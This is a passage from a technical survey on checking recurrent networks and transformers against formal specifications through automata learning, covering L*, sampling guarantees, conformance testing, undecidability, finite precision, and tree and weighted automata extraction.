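The hypothesis-based method uses a DFA sampling algorithm to generate random words, both ones that H accepts and ones that H rejects, and tries to avoid repetitions. Only words that H rejects can reveal a mismatch in PDV's one-sided test. If H accepts most words, a plain random sample contains few that it rejects, which probably explains part of the hypothesis-based method's advantage.

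The network-guided method searches the tree of all words, starting from the empty word. It gives each word w the priority 1/|val(w) − 0.5|, so it favours words whose score val(w) is close to the acceptance threshold of 0.5. Khmelnitsky and colleagues blame this function for the poor result, since it does not lead the search towards likely mistakes. A network can misclassify a word with high confidence, and a violation scored 0.99 then gets a low priority. The function also does not use H or A, so the search spends time on words near the threshold that the specification permits anyway. The result is evidence only against this function, and a better one might still use the scores.

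The faster method weakens the theorem's guarantee. The 109 mistakes equal PDV's number in the main experiment, so that experiment evidently drew its words from the hypothesis too. Its distribution therefore changed with every hypothesis, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed one. Muškardin states more generally that tests guided by the hypothesis do not directly permit PAC guarantees. At best, the last test bounds the mismatches under the distribution that the last hypothesis produced. Avoiding repetitions also makes the words dependent on one another.

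PDV can restore the guarantee in two ways. It can follow the guided search with an ordinary random sample, or it can draw only forbidden words by applying the same sampling algorithm to the complement of A, which stays the same throughout the run. The second option also helps a learner of violations.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing, which black box checking used for finite-state systems, also derives its words from the hypothesis. In the classical W-method, each test word consists of an access word that leads to a state of H, a middle part that continues from there, and a suffix that distinguishes the state H should then be in from its other states. If the middle parts include all words of up to k + 1 letters, the tests distinguish H from any system that behaves differently and has at most k more states. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, by Kruger, Junges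 and Rot (2026), calls such a set of tests k-complete.

In the second round of the earlier "no bb" example, H has three states, with the access words "empty word", b and bb, and the suffixes "empty word" and b tell them apart. The network's language needs four states, one more than H, so k = 1 is enough. With seven middle parts of up to two letters, there are 3 · 7 · 2 = 42 combinations. One of them is bb followed by aa, the violation that PDV otherwise had to find by chance. With k = 0, the network and H agree on all 18 combinations. If the network accepted again only after twenty a's, its language would need 22 states, and a test set certain to find the fault would have about 12.6 million combinations.

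Nobody knows a suitable k for a trained network. Kruger and colleagues also note that for any finite set of tests, one can construct a machine that passes them all and still differs from H. Conformance testing can therefore find mismatches between a network and H, but it cannot prove that there are none.

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) mainly use random-W, which builds each test from an access word, a randomly chosen middle part and a distinguishing suffix. A test can therefore explore from a remote state without first having to reach it by chance.

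Muškardin's thesis reports a comparison with two other equivalence tests, the partition search of Weiss and colleagues and random sampling with PAC sizes. All three worked with L* on networks with two layers of 50 units. The networks had learned the seven Tomita languages with 100% accuracy on training and validation data, and each extraction had 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states of the final automaton:

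| Tomita language | Partition search | Random sampling | Model-guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so each entry is a lower bound on the size of a correct automaton. The two-state automaton for the first language must therefore be wrong about the network, although it describes the training language perfectly. Random sampling and the partition search both stopped too early on every language except the fourth. The exact sizes matter little, because they do not show how often the smaller automata are wrong and each row describes one representative run.

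In a run on the third language, random sampling and model-guided testing both quickly reached the five-state automaton of the training language. Random sampling then needed 33,929 words to find a mismatch with the network, while model-guided testing needed 1,428. A PAC test with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.01 draws about 6,700 random words in the third round, so in this run it would have accepted the five-state automaton.

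After that first mismatch, model-guided testing needed 4 to 124 words to find each of the next six, and the hypothesis grew to 431 states. Random sampling needed 20,143 and 30,111 words to find its next two, then stopped with a hypothesis of 46 states. Each mismatch adds states in the region where the network misbehaves. Model-guided testing, unlike random sampling, uses the access words of these states to reach that region again in later tests.

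The difference was even larger for a network trained on balanced brackets, nested at most five deep, with the letters a to z allowed in between. Random sampling with ε = 0.001, γ = 0.01 and words of 4 to 20 symbols found two counterexamples and then accepted its hypothesis. Random-W refuted that hypothesis six times, after 15 to 354 words (166 on average). Only two of the 28 symbols are brackets, so a random word contains less than one bracket on average, and nested brackets are very rare.

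Muškardin also tried a method that prefers symbols that change the hypothesis's state. Letters leave the state unchanged in this language, so the method concentrates on brackets, and it needed between 1 and 14 words. It relies on knowledge of the task. If a network mishandled long runs of letters, the same preference would make the fault harder to find.

These experiments test for any difference between a network and its automaton, but a property check only has to find differences that could hide a violation. An automaton with 15,084 states may describe thousands of deviations that the specification permits. Muškardin did not measure how many property violations the guided tests find. The best evidence on this is the comparison by Khmelnitsky and colleagues, where the advantage was much smaller, at 109 against 94.

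A low error on sampled data does not show that the automaton is close enough either. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry in a 2023 competition on extracting simple models from networks. For one network, the entry's 18-state automaton was wrong on 0.0002% of a hidden validation set, yet a stronger equivalence test still found many counterexamples. For another network, going from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error only from 0.12% to 0.075%. The 18-state automaton suited the competition, which rewarded small models that predict well. When verifying a safety property, however, any of the remaining counterexamples could be an input on which the network violates the property.

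### Side information and incomplete teachers

Recent work on automata learning reduces the need for equivalence queries by giving the learner extra knowledge. None of the three methods below was tested on neural networks in the work that introduced it, and two depend on assumptions that may not hold for a trained network.

Kruger and colleagues study systems in which every output after the first error is also an error. The learner can therefore stop each query and test at the first error. It can also use a reference automaton that excludes words known to cause errors. With a complete and correct reference, the learner needed 8,368 input symbols to learn a model of a lithography component with 115 states. Without a reference, it had found only 73 states when it reached its limit of a million symbols, and the standard algorithm had found 27.

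For a network, this assumption can hide the fault that the check should find. The specification "no bb" makes every rejection final, but the network in the example accepts bbaa. A learner that stops reading at bb never tests bbaa, so it misses the fault. Wrong references also caused errors in experiments on models of the TLS security protocol. When the algorithm relied on a reference that wrongly excluded some words, between 56% and 87% of the runs ended with an incorrect model, depending on how the researchers had produced the reference.

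Fica and Otop supply the knowledge as rewriting rules. For example, the rule aa → a means that repeating the action a has no further effect. Before each equivalence query, their algorithm checks that, from every state of H, the two sides of each rule lead to the same state. If a rule fails this check, the algorithm constructs two words that are equivalent under the rule but that H classifies differently, and one membership query shows which is a counterexample. The check saved 94% to 98% of the equivalence queries on average for automata composed of two independent parts, but only 15% for automata with one repeatable action.

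Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target. A rule about a network usually describes what the network should do, which training does not guarantee. The safe way to use such a rule is to run the network on both words. If the network classifies them alike, H is wrong on one of them; otherwise, the network breaks the rule, which may be worth reporting.

The third method fits PDV more closely. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, consider problems with several acceptable answers. Their teacher can reply "don't know" to a membership query, and can add facts of the form "if this word is accepted, so is that one". A SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, fills the gaps in the observation table. On a benchmark where the learner must find a language that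 contains one set and avoids another, their tool solved 98% of the instances in 6 seconds on average, while an earlier tool solved 96% in 24 seconds.

Reaching a favourable verdict in PDV is a problem of this kind, because H only has to fit between L(R) and L(A). Standard L* still requires H to match the network's answer on words in L(A) but outside L(R). A learner that could either accept or reject those words might produce a smaller automaton, but it would still have to establish that H contains L(R), which for a network again means sampling.

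### What a report of the check must state

"Satisfied with 99.95% confidence" is not a usable result on its own. A reader can judge it only if the report gives the following:

- **The distribution.** This means the letter probabilities and the stopping probability, or whatever other generator produced the words. If the words came from the hypothesis or the partition search, the report should say so and should not attach ε and γ to them.
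- **ε and γ**, with the formula that turned them into a sample size.
- **The number of words actually run**, in the last test and in total. If a time limit cut the sampling short, the planned number is irrelevant.
- **The lengths of the words**, as counts and not only as a mean. With a stopping probability of 0.01, a test of 16,600 words contains about 150 words of exactly ten letters. Finding no violation among 150 words supports a bound of only about 5% for that length at the same γ. A user whose inputs all have ten letters should draw all the test words at that length.

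## When the loop does not stop, and what it costs

PDV runs until it finds a real violation or a hypothesis that passes its tests. Some runs find neither in a reasonable time, which can happen for three reasons.

The network's language may not be regular. Every hypothesis is then wrong on some word, so L* can go on adding states for ever.

The language may also be regular but need a very large DFA. To decide whether the twentieth symbol from the end of a binary string is a 1, a DFA has to record the last 20 symbols in its state, which takes 2²⁰ states, about a million.

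Finally, the network may follow a language with a small DFA except for scattered errors. L* has to reproduce every error that the tests uncover. A single misclassified word of length ℓ can add up to ℓ + 1 states, because the automaton has to recognise each prefix of that word. Twenty such words of 49 letters can add about a thousand states to a small DFA. The language of such a network is either non-regular or regular with a large DFA, but scattered errors still need separate treatment because they may be the faults the user is looking for.

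### Undecidability with exact arithmetic

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that finite recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The simulation takes linear time, and a network of about 1,000 units can run any program. Each unit outputs 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. A single unit can store a stack of binary digits as a fraction. To push a 0, the network replaces the stored value g with g/4 + 1/4, which moves the earlier digits to less significant places without losing them. The construction therefore needs numbers of unlimited precision.

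In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) apply this construction to language models, which assign a weight to every word. Their networks have one hidden layer, rational weights, exact arithmetic and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether such a network and a probabilistic automaton give every word the same weight.

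The proof turns any Turing machine M into a network that reads words over the one-letter alphabet {a} and simulates one step of M per letter. One hidden unit stays at 0 until M halts. While it is 0, the network gives probability ½ to another a and ½ to the end of the word, so a word of n a's has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A single-state probabilistic automaton produces the same weights. The two models therefore agree on every word exactly when M never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

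Verification means checking whether the network accepts any word that A forbids. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this problem is also undecidable for their networks when a network accepts the words whose weight reaches a fixed cut-off. Bollig's emptiness theorem covers acceptors with a ReLU hidden layer, a sigmoid output and a threshold of ½. He starts from probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between finitely many states, and stores the probability of each state in one hidden value. Such an automaton has a different transition matrix for each letter, but the network has only one matrix for its hidden state, so Bollig gives every state one copy per letter. A two-state automaton over two letters therefore needs four hidden values. No algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any word with probability at least ½, so none can decide whether such a network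 accepts any word.

Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open problem whether it is decidable if a DFA accepts exactly the words above a network's cut-off. This is undecidable for Bollig's acceptors, because when the DFA rejects every word, the problem becomes whether L(R) is empty, which is itself undecidable. Two DFAs, by contrast, can be compared in polynomial time (*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, 2020). None of these undecidability proofs covers LSTMs or GRUs directly.

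### What finite precision changes

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, object that practical networks do not meet the assumptions of Siegelmann and Sontag. The simulated machine reads its whole input and then computes for any number of steps, while a practical network does a fixed amount of work per symbol. A 32-bit number can also hold only about 15 stack pushes. Bollig's construction does a fixed amount of work per symbol, so only the objection about precision applies to it.

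On a real computer, a hidden state of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(bd) values. Every such network therefore has a regular language, so L* would eventually terminate and an exhaustive search could settle any property. But with 100 hidden values of 32 bits, the bound is 2^3200 states, or about 10^963. Finite precision turns a non-regular language into a regular one, but its DFA may be far too large to learn, in which case L* still won't finish in practice.

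The termination argument also requires that the network classifies each word the same way every time. Graphics processors can round differently when the batch size changes, which may change the classification of a word whose score is close to the threshold. An implementation should therefore store the first classification of each word and reuse it.

Comparing a network with an automaton is still hard at lower precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton give any word up to a certain length weights that differ by more than a given value. This holds even for networks that store each value in two bits, and the proof extends to LSTMs and GRUs. For exact ReLU networks, deciding equivalence up to a length bound written in binary is EXP-hard, so the worst case takes exponential time.

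The architecture affects how soon a network departs from a small DFA. Weiss and colleagues show that with finite precision and a fixed amount of work per symbol, GRUs and Elman networks with the tanh activation are finite-state, while LSTMs and ReLU networks can count. An LSTM can add 1 to a memory value for each a and subtract 1 for each b. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1, which leaves no room for an unbounded counter. (The LSTM's counter is unbounded only if one ignores the largest number that the hardware can store.)

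An LSTM and a GRU, each with ten dimensions, were trained on words of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256, while the GRU accepted words with one b too many from n = 39. The LSTM's counter also drifts. For example, if it rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b, it is off by 1 after 100 a's and 100 b's. A DFA that matches the intended language up to n = 256 needs 514 states, and L* would have to learn most of them before it reached the LSTM's first errors.

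### Balanced parentheses: steady growth, then errors

In a similar case from their extraction study, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on balanced parentheses with the letters a to z allowed anywhere. The roughly 44,600 training words had up to 11 levels of nesting, and both networks classified all of them correctly. The language is not regular, but a DFA can recognise it up to nesting depth D with D + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to D and one rejecting state.

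Each extraction had 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues ran L* once with the partition search and once with random words, up to 1,000 of each length:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Greatest depth learned | Agreement with the network on its training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition search | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random words | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Partition search | 8 | 99.98% |
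| LSTM | Random words | 3 | 94.19% |

With the partition search, each hypothesis described balanced parentheses up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. For the GRU, the search returned `))`, then `(())`, then `((()))`, continuing up to eight nested pairs. Random sampling found `))` in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the partition search. It then took 32.6 seconds to find `(()i)ma` and found nothing more. Only about one in 615,000 random words of length four is `(())`.

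The pattern broke after depth 8, when the next counterexample was an unbalanced word that the GRU accepts. L* then built an automaton that was almost right for balanced parentheses. A single run thus showed first the steady growth of a non-regular language and then the network's errors. A user who wants to know whether the network accepts only balanced words can stop at the unbalanced word, because it shows that the network does not.

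The search for counterexamples was relatively quick. The ten searches for the GRU took about 50 seconds in total, an eighth of the time limit. The LSTM's run ended while L* was still processing the last counterexample.

### Email addresses: errors from the start

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 characters. Each address is a name that begins with a letter, followed by an @, a domain, and an ending such as .com, .net or .co.uk. A DFA with 13 states recognises this language. The network classified all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly.

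The search took 1.6 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepts 25.net, and later found that it also accepts 5x.nem and 2hs.net. None of the three contains an @. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the valid address that the researchers had supplied at the start.

After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, more than ten times as many as the intended language needs. Its accuracy on the training set was close to that of random guessing. The search refuted it within 4.43 seconds, and L* did not finish the next refinement in the rest of the 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

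The extraction failed, but a property check on the same network would have succeeded. The specification "every accepted word contains an @" needs only two states, and the network violates it by accepting 25.net. If the loop checks each counterexample against the specification, as recommended earlier, it stops at this violation long before the hypothesis reaches 134 states.

### How many queries L* needs

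For an alphabet of k letters, a DFA with n states has kn transitions. To find out where each one leads, the learner compares it with the known states, using up to n − 1 distinguishing suffixes. This gives about kn² membership queries. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, give the bound for the best known learners as

O(kn² + n log m),

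where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

In the main experiment of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the final automata averaged 26 states with PDV and 319 with full extraction. With five letters, the estimated number of queries, kn², is about 3,400 for 26 states and 509,000 for 319, so twelve times as many states require about 150 times as many queries. The measured averages were seven to eight times higher than these estimates in both cases, probably because they include the random test words and the queries used to process counterexamples. For the 134-state email hypothesis, which has a larger alphabet, kn² is already about 680,000.

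The term n log m applies only if the learner processes counterexamples efficiently. Angluin's original L* does not, because it adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table as a new row. With 26 states and a five-letter alphabet, the table can grow to about 36,000 cells if the counterexamples are 10 letters long, and to about 328,000 if they are 100 letters long. Random sampling easily produces words that long.

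Later learners use binary search to extract one suffix from each counterexample w. They split w into u and v, then replace u with the short word that represents the state H reaches after u. If u is empty, the result is w itself. If u is all of w, the result is the short word for H's final state, and the network classifies that word as H classifies w. Because w is a counterexample, the network classifies these two results differently, so its classification must change at some split in between. Binary search finds where in about log₂ m runs of the network.

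In the "no bb" example, H had three states, represented by the empty word, b and bb, and the counterexample was bbaa. The learner cuts this word and replaces the part before the cut with the representative of the state H has reached. If it cuts after bb, the word is still bbaa, which the network accepts. If it cuts after bba, H is still in the state of bb, so the word becomes bba, which the network rejects. The different answers show that bb and bba belong to different states and that the suffix a separates them. Angluin's version finds the same suffix but also adds bba and bbaa as rows. The version of L* in Weiss and colleagues' supplement adds only a suffix.

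With any learner, it is worth shortening a sampled counterexample before processing it. One can delete one letter at a time, keeping a deletion only if the network and H still disagree on the shorter word. A single pass over a word of 111 letters takes 111 runs of the network, while adding all the word's prefixes to a table with five letters and 26 columns can take more than 14,000 runs.

### The cost of running the network

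The time per query varies widely, so users should time their own network before they choose a limit. Sampling for the DNA classifier of Mayr and colleagues took about 8 milliseconds per word. At that speed, 3,400 queries take 27 seconds and 509,000 take 68 minutes. Full extraction in the experiment of Khmelnitsky and colleagues averaged about 0.12 milliseconds per query.

Two measures reduce the running time without changing the answers, apart from the rounding differences mentioned above. One is to run many words in a single batch. When L* adds a suffix, it needs one new answer per row, and these answers don't depend on each other. A table for 26 states and five letters has about 131 rows, and one for 319 states has about 1,600. The words in a random test are also independent, so they can be batched too. The binary search has to run its words one after another, but there are only a few.

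The other way to save time is to store hidden states. Vaandrager and colleagues also count input symbols, because the time needed to learn a real system is proportional to them. Their bound on the number of symbols is O(kmn² + nm log m), since a software system usually has to start from its initial state for every query. A recurrent network can resume from any stored hidden state. If the state after a row's 50-letter prefix is stored, a three-letter suffix takes three updates instead of 53.

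Memory limits how many states one can keep. The largest LSTM in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' experiment has four layers of 600 units, so its state has 4,800 numbers including the memory cells, or about 19 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Storing the state for each of 1,600 rows takes about 31 megabytes. Storing it for all 3.7 million words that an average full extraction queried would take about 71 gigabytes, so it is better to keep only the states for the rows.

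### Newer learners

TTT and L# are later alternatives to L*. TTT arranges the distinguishing suffixes in a tree, so it can place a new word by following one branch instead of filling a whole row. L#, introduced by Vaandrager and colleagues, keeps all answers in a tree of observed words. It looks for pairs of nodes that are "apart", meaning that some continuation has already produced different outputs from them, so they must belong to different states. This tree replaces the separate store of past answers that an L* implementation has to maintain. When the system being learned is a network, the tree's nodes would also be a natural place to keep hidden states.

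L# matches the query complexity of the best algorithms derived from L*. Vaandrager and colleagues found it competitive with the highly optimised algorithms in LearnLib, a standard library for automata learning. Their benchmarks were finite-state models of software and hardware, so they do not show how much time L# or TTT would save on a recurrent network. Both should be much faster than Angluin's original table when counterexamples are long. However, no learner avoids the kn² term, so a DFA with 100,000 states is still too large to learn in practice.

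A better learner also cannot make up for weak tests. In *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) used L# to learn models of 596 implementations of the TLS security protocol. With about 2.6 million interactions, 75.9% of the models were wrong because the tests had accepted them too early. With 14.3 million interactions, 32.6% were still wrong. They call testing the hypothesis the main bottleneck in learning models of real systems. But in the two extractions by Weiss and colleagues, most of the time went into refining the hypothesis, so it is worth measuring both parts before replacing either.

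### Stopping rules and the last hypothesis

Weiss and colleagues report that some networks led to DFAs with more than 30,000 states, and they limit either the running time or the size of the automaton. The value of the last hypothesis depends on which limit ended the run.

If a time limit interrupts L* while it is filling its table, a counterexample has already refuted the last complete hypothesis, as in the email run. That hypothesis may still be a good approximation, but it is wrong on at least one word. If the limit interrupts a random test instead, the hypothesis has passed every word tried so far, but the smaller sample supports only a larger ε. For example, if PDV's tenth test stops after 5,000 of its planned 29,100 words, ε rises from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

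A learner that stops at a limit on states or rounds returns an untested automaton. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky et al., 2023) uses a variant of L\* that adds exactly one state per round, and caps the number of rounds because the variant may never stop on a non-regular language. At the cap, the variant builds one more automaton from the latest counterexample and returns it without another test. A correct DFA must still have at least as many states as the learner has separated.

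If the tests stop at a certain word length, the result does not cover longer words. For words up to that length, the result is certain if the tests covered every one. A five-letter alphabet gives about 12.2 million words of up to ten letters, and each takes one update of the network if the hidden states are stored.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also stop if more than ten splits of the hidden-state partition produce no counterexample. The hypothesis has then been tested only on the words the search happened to try, so no ε or γ applies to it.

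An interrupted run can still support a statistical claim about the property. Suppose PDV has drawn M random words across all its rounds, always from the same distribution, and none violates the specification. Then, with confidence 1 − γ, the total probability of violations is at most ln(1/γ)/M, regardless of when or why the run stopped and even if L* never came close to a correct automaton. Let p be the true probability of a violation. The claim is false only if M is greater than ln(1/γ)/p, and the chance that that many words contain no violation is at most γ. For 100,000 words and γ = 5 · 10⁻⁴, the bound is 7.6 · 10⁻⁵.

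### Telling the causes apart

The counterexamples are the best evidence of why a run does not stop. For each one, the user can compare the network's answer with the intended answer. If the specification is only partial, a person may have to decide what the intended answer is.

| Cause | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-regular language | The network answers as intended; counterexamples follow a pattern and get longer; the hypothesis grows by a similar amount each time | Limit the length or nesting depth, or learn a richer kind of automaton |
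| Very large DFA | The network answers as intended; the task requires remembering many separate facts | Split the specification, use a more efficient learner, or allow more time |
| Scattered errors | The network misclassifies counterexamples; they show no simple pattern; the hypothesis grows in leaps | Check every counterexample against the specification, test random words directly, and retrain |

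These signs are not proof, because a learner that has reached depth 8 cannot distinguish a network that handles nesting up to depth 1,000 from one that handles any depth. Marzouk and de la Higuera list a related question as open: whether one can decide if a network trained on a regular language has itself learned a regular language. Causes can also follow one another in a single run, as they did for the parentheses.

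Splitting the specification helps when a requirement combines many independent conditions. The earlier XML requirement, that every opening tag has a later closing tag of the same name, needs 1,024 states for ten tag names. For a learner that has to reproduce the whole requirement over an alphabet of 20 tags, kn² is about 21 million queries. The user can instead check ten two-state specifications, one per tag name, and the network meets the full requirement exactly when it meets all ten. Splitting doesn't simplify the network's language, but each hypothesis has to exclude fewer words, so PDV may finish with smaller automata.

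For scattered errors, a larger automaton is often the wrong goal. Ye and colleagues added artificial noise to several hundred random DFAs and measured whether the learned automaton was closer to the original DFA than the noisy version was. It usually was when the noise was random, for example when each word had a small chance of being misclassified. When the noise came from a counter, the learned automaton was closer to the noisy version. They also proved that random misclassification almost surely produces a language that no program can enumerate, so no DFA can match it exactly.

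Smoothing out random errors helps someone recover the intended language, but it can mislead a verifier, since the learned automaton may satisfy the specification only because it has lost the errors that violate it. Trained networks may also make more systematic errors than this artificial noise, as the addresses without an @ suggest. When errors are scattered, though, plain random testing is a better use of the remaining time than further refinement. It caught more violated specifications than PDV in the earlier comparison. The misclassified words it finds can be added to the training set, but retraining changes the network's language, so the check has to start again with an empty table.

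## Choosing another kind of automaton

A DFA is the wrong model for some networks, however long L* runs. No DFA can match brackets nested to any depth, assign a probability to each word, or read a sequence of prices. Other kinds of automata can, and learners similar to L* can infer them from a network. But PDV also has to search the learned model for forbidden words, and for some of these automata no algorithm can do that.

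### Nested words

Many bracketed formats are *visibly pushdown languages*, in which each letter of the alphabet has a fixed type. Push letters open a level, pop letters close one, and internal letters do neither. In XML, opening tags are push letters and closing tags are pop letters. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (Barbot, Bollig and colleagues, 2021) learns grammars for these languages by turning every well-matched word into a tree.

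In this encoding, a leaf stands for the empty word. A push letter has a left branch that holds the word inside the brackets and a right branch that starts with the matching pop letter. Pop and internal letters have a single branch for whatever follows them. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, the word aabb becomes a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)), where □ is a leaf.

A deterministic tree automaton reads a tree from the leaves upwards. The state it gives a node depends only on the node's letter and the states of its branches. Two states, q and r, are enough for balanced brackets of any depth:

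- A leaf gets the state q.
- A b above q gets the state r.
- An a above q on the left and r on the right gets the state q.

Every other combination fails, and the automaton accepts if the root has state q. In aabb, the inner a gets q, so the outer a again has q on its left and r on its right, and the root gets q.

The learner works like L*, but with trees instead of prefixes. It replaces suffixes with contexts, which are trees with one gap. Two trees share a state until putting them in the gap of some context produces different outputs from the network. Counterexamples supply new trees and contexts. Barbot and colleagues looked for counterexamples by combining random sampling with A*, a best-first search, over the network's hidden states.

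The property check remains decidable if the specification is a DFA or a visibly pushdown language with the same division of the alphabet. The check builds the same product as for DFAs, but searches it from the leaves up, computing which pairs of states some tree can reach. PDV could therefore check a network against the full nesting rule for XML, which was not possible with DFAs.

The user has to know the division of the alphabet in advance. The learner in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) also needs this division, though it learns from a fixed set of labelled words instead of queries. Some languages have no such division. Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) give palindromes as an example in an online comment on the tree method. The same letter would have to open a level in the first half of a palindrome and close one in the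 second.

Another way to get a grammar starts with ordinary L*. On balanced parentheses, L* produced a series of DFAs, each handling one more level of nesting. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, recover the rules by which such a series grows and convert them into a context-free grammar. Checking this grammar against a DFA is also decidable. However, they report that networks become less accurate as the nesting deepens. The grammar continues the pattern to any depth, so a favourable check is no evidence about the network at depths where the network no longer follows the pattern.

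### Words that the tree encoding leaves out

Da Silva and Yovine replace the A* search with random trees, using the same sample-size formula as PDV. Their version needs only the network's accept-or-reject answers. At ε = γ = 0.005, it used between 1,062 and 4,873 queries per language to learn grammars for the 15 visibly pushdown languages from the earlier study.

Da Silva and Yovine also found a gap in the original method. Only well-matched words have a tree of the right shape, and the original learner records a rejection for every other tree without running the network. If a network accepts an ill-matched word such as aab, the table will not include that result. They added a detector that runs the network on ill-matched words. On the 15 languages, it found no accepted word in 24,228 attempts, as expected, because those targets reject all ill-matched words by construction.

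A transformer trained on balanced brackets gave a very different result. With ε = γ = 0.05, the original way of answering queries produced exactly the two-rule grammar of balanced brackets after 136 queries. But during the same run the detector tried 78 ill-matched trees, and the network accepted the words of 33. The grammar would have passed a check against the requirement "only balanced words", which the network violates.

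In a second version, the learner records the network's actual outputs on ill-matched words. With this change, the tree automaton for the transformer grew from 2 states to 53. The transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 ill-matched trees, of which 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones. These figures do not estimate how often the transformer errs, because the learner chose the trees and several trees can represent the same word. On an artificial target that also accepts balanced words with one extra closing bracket in front, all 1,777 accepted ill-matched trees had too many closing brackets, so the pattern of accepted trees identified the target's fault.

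Anyone who checks a network through a learned grammar should therefore also run the network on ill-matched words.

### Networks that output numbers

A network may output a probability or a score instead of accepting or rejecting. If the requirement concerns only whether the output reaches a fixed threshold, the network is still an acceptor and the ordinary loop applies. If the numbers themselves matter, the usual model is a weighted finite automaton. It keeps a vector with one entry per state, and each letter multiplies this vector by a matrix. For a word σ₁…σₙ, the output is

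W(σ₁…σₙ) = αᵀ · M(σ₁) · … · M(σₙ) · β,

where α is the initial vector and β the final one. Take two states with α = (1, 0), β = (0, 1) and the matrices

M(a) = [1 1; 0 1],  M(b) = [1 −1; 0 1],

with a semicolon between rows. Each a adds 1 to the second entry of the vector and each b subtracts 1, so the output is the number of a's minus the number of b's. The words with a positive output do not form a regular language, although the automaton has only two states.

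The learner fills a table as L* does, but each cell holds the network's output for the row's prefix followed by the column's suffix. This table is called a Hankel matrix. In the example, with the suffixes ε (the empty word) and a, the prefixes ε, a and aa have the rows (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). L* would need a state for each distinct row, but a weighted automaton needs one only for each linearly independent row. The third row therefore adds no state, because it is twice the second minus the first. Spectral learning computes the automaton from the table with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size. With a trained network, small deviations make almost all rows independent, so in practice one keeps only the largest components.

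Equivalence queries remain the hard part. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2020), Okudono, Waga and colleagues combine a weighted version of L* with a search guided by hidden states. They fit a regression that predicts the automaton's state vector from the network's hidden state. The search compares the outputs of the network and the automaton word by word, and stops extending a word if its predicted vector is close to one already explored. The regression replaces the regions used in the search of Weiss and colleagues, and it has the same weakness. If it maps two hidden states that behave differently to nearby vectors, the search can miss a counterexample.

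Wickramasinghe and colleagues propose combining spectral learning with a partition of the hidden states. For each test word, their algorithm compares the outputs of the weighted automaton, the partition and the network. If the automaton differs from the other two, the word is a counterexample, and its prefixes and suffixes are added to the table. If the partition differs from the other two, the algorithm splits a region. They report no experiments. A partition with finitely many regions, each with one output, can produce only finitely many numbers, so it can approximate probabilities to within a tolerance but not an unbounded count like the one above.

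The main drawback of weighted automata is in the property check. Probabilistic automata are a special case of weighted automata, so the undecidability result behind Bollig's theorem applies to weighted automata too, and PDV's product search has no general counterpart. One option is to check only words up to a fixed length.

Another option is to learn a deterministic model. Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite a 2019 extension of L* by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav that learns probabilistic deterministic automata. In these, each word follows a single path, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path. If each transition with probability p has length −ln p, the most probable forbidden word corresponds to a shortest path through the product of the learned automaton and the complement of A, which standard algorithms find quickly. This would suit the log classifier described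 earlier, which compares a log's predicted probability with a threshold.

### Grouping letters and splitting the groups

A vocabulary of 10,000 words makes the L* table unmanageable. One can group the words, learn an automaton over the groups, and split a group when it causes an error. *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, 2012) automated this for software whose inputs carry data values. A component called the mapper translates between the learner's abstract inputs and the system's concrete ones.

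Their running example is a login procedure in which a user registers a name and a password, both arbitrary numbers, and later logs in with them. Four abstract inputs are enough: register, correct login, wrong login and log out. Whether a login is correct depends on earlier inputs, so the mapper has to remember values. It finds out which comparisons matter as follows:

1. At first the mapper ignores all values. During learning, it sends a fresh number every time.
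2. During testing, it draws numbers from a small range, so some of them repeat.
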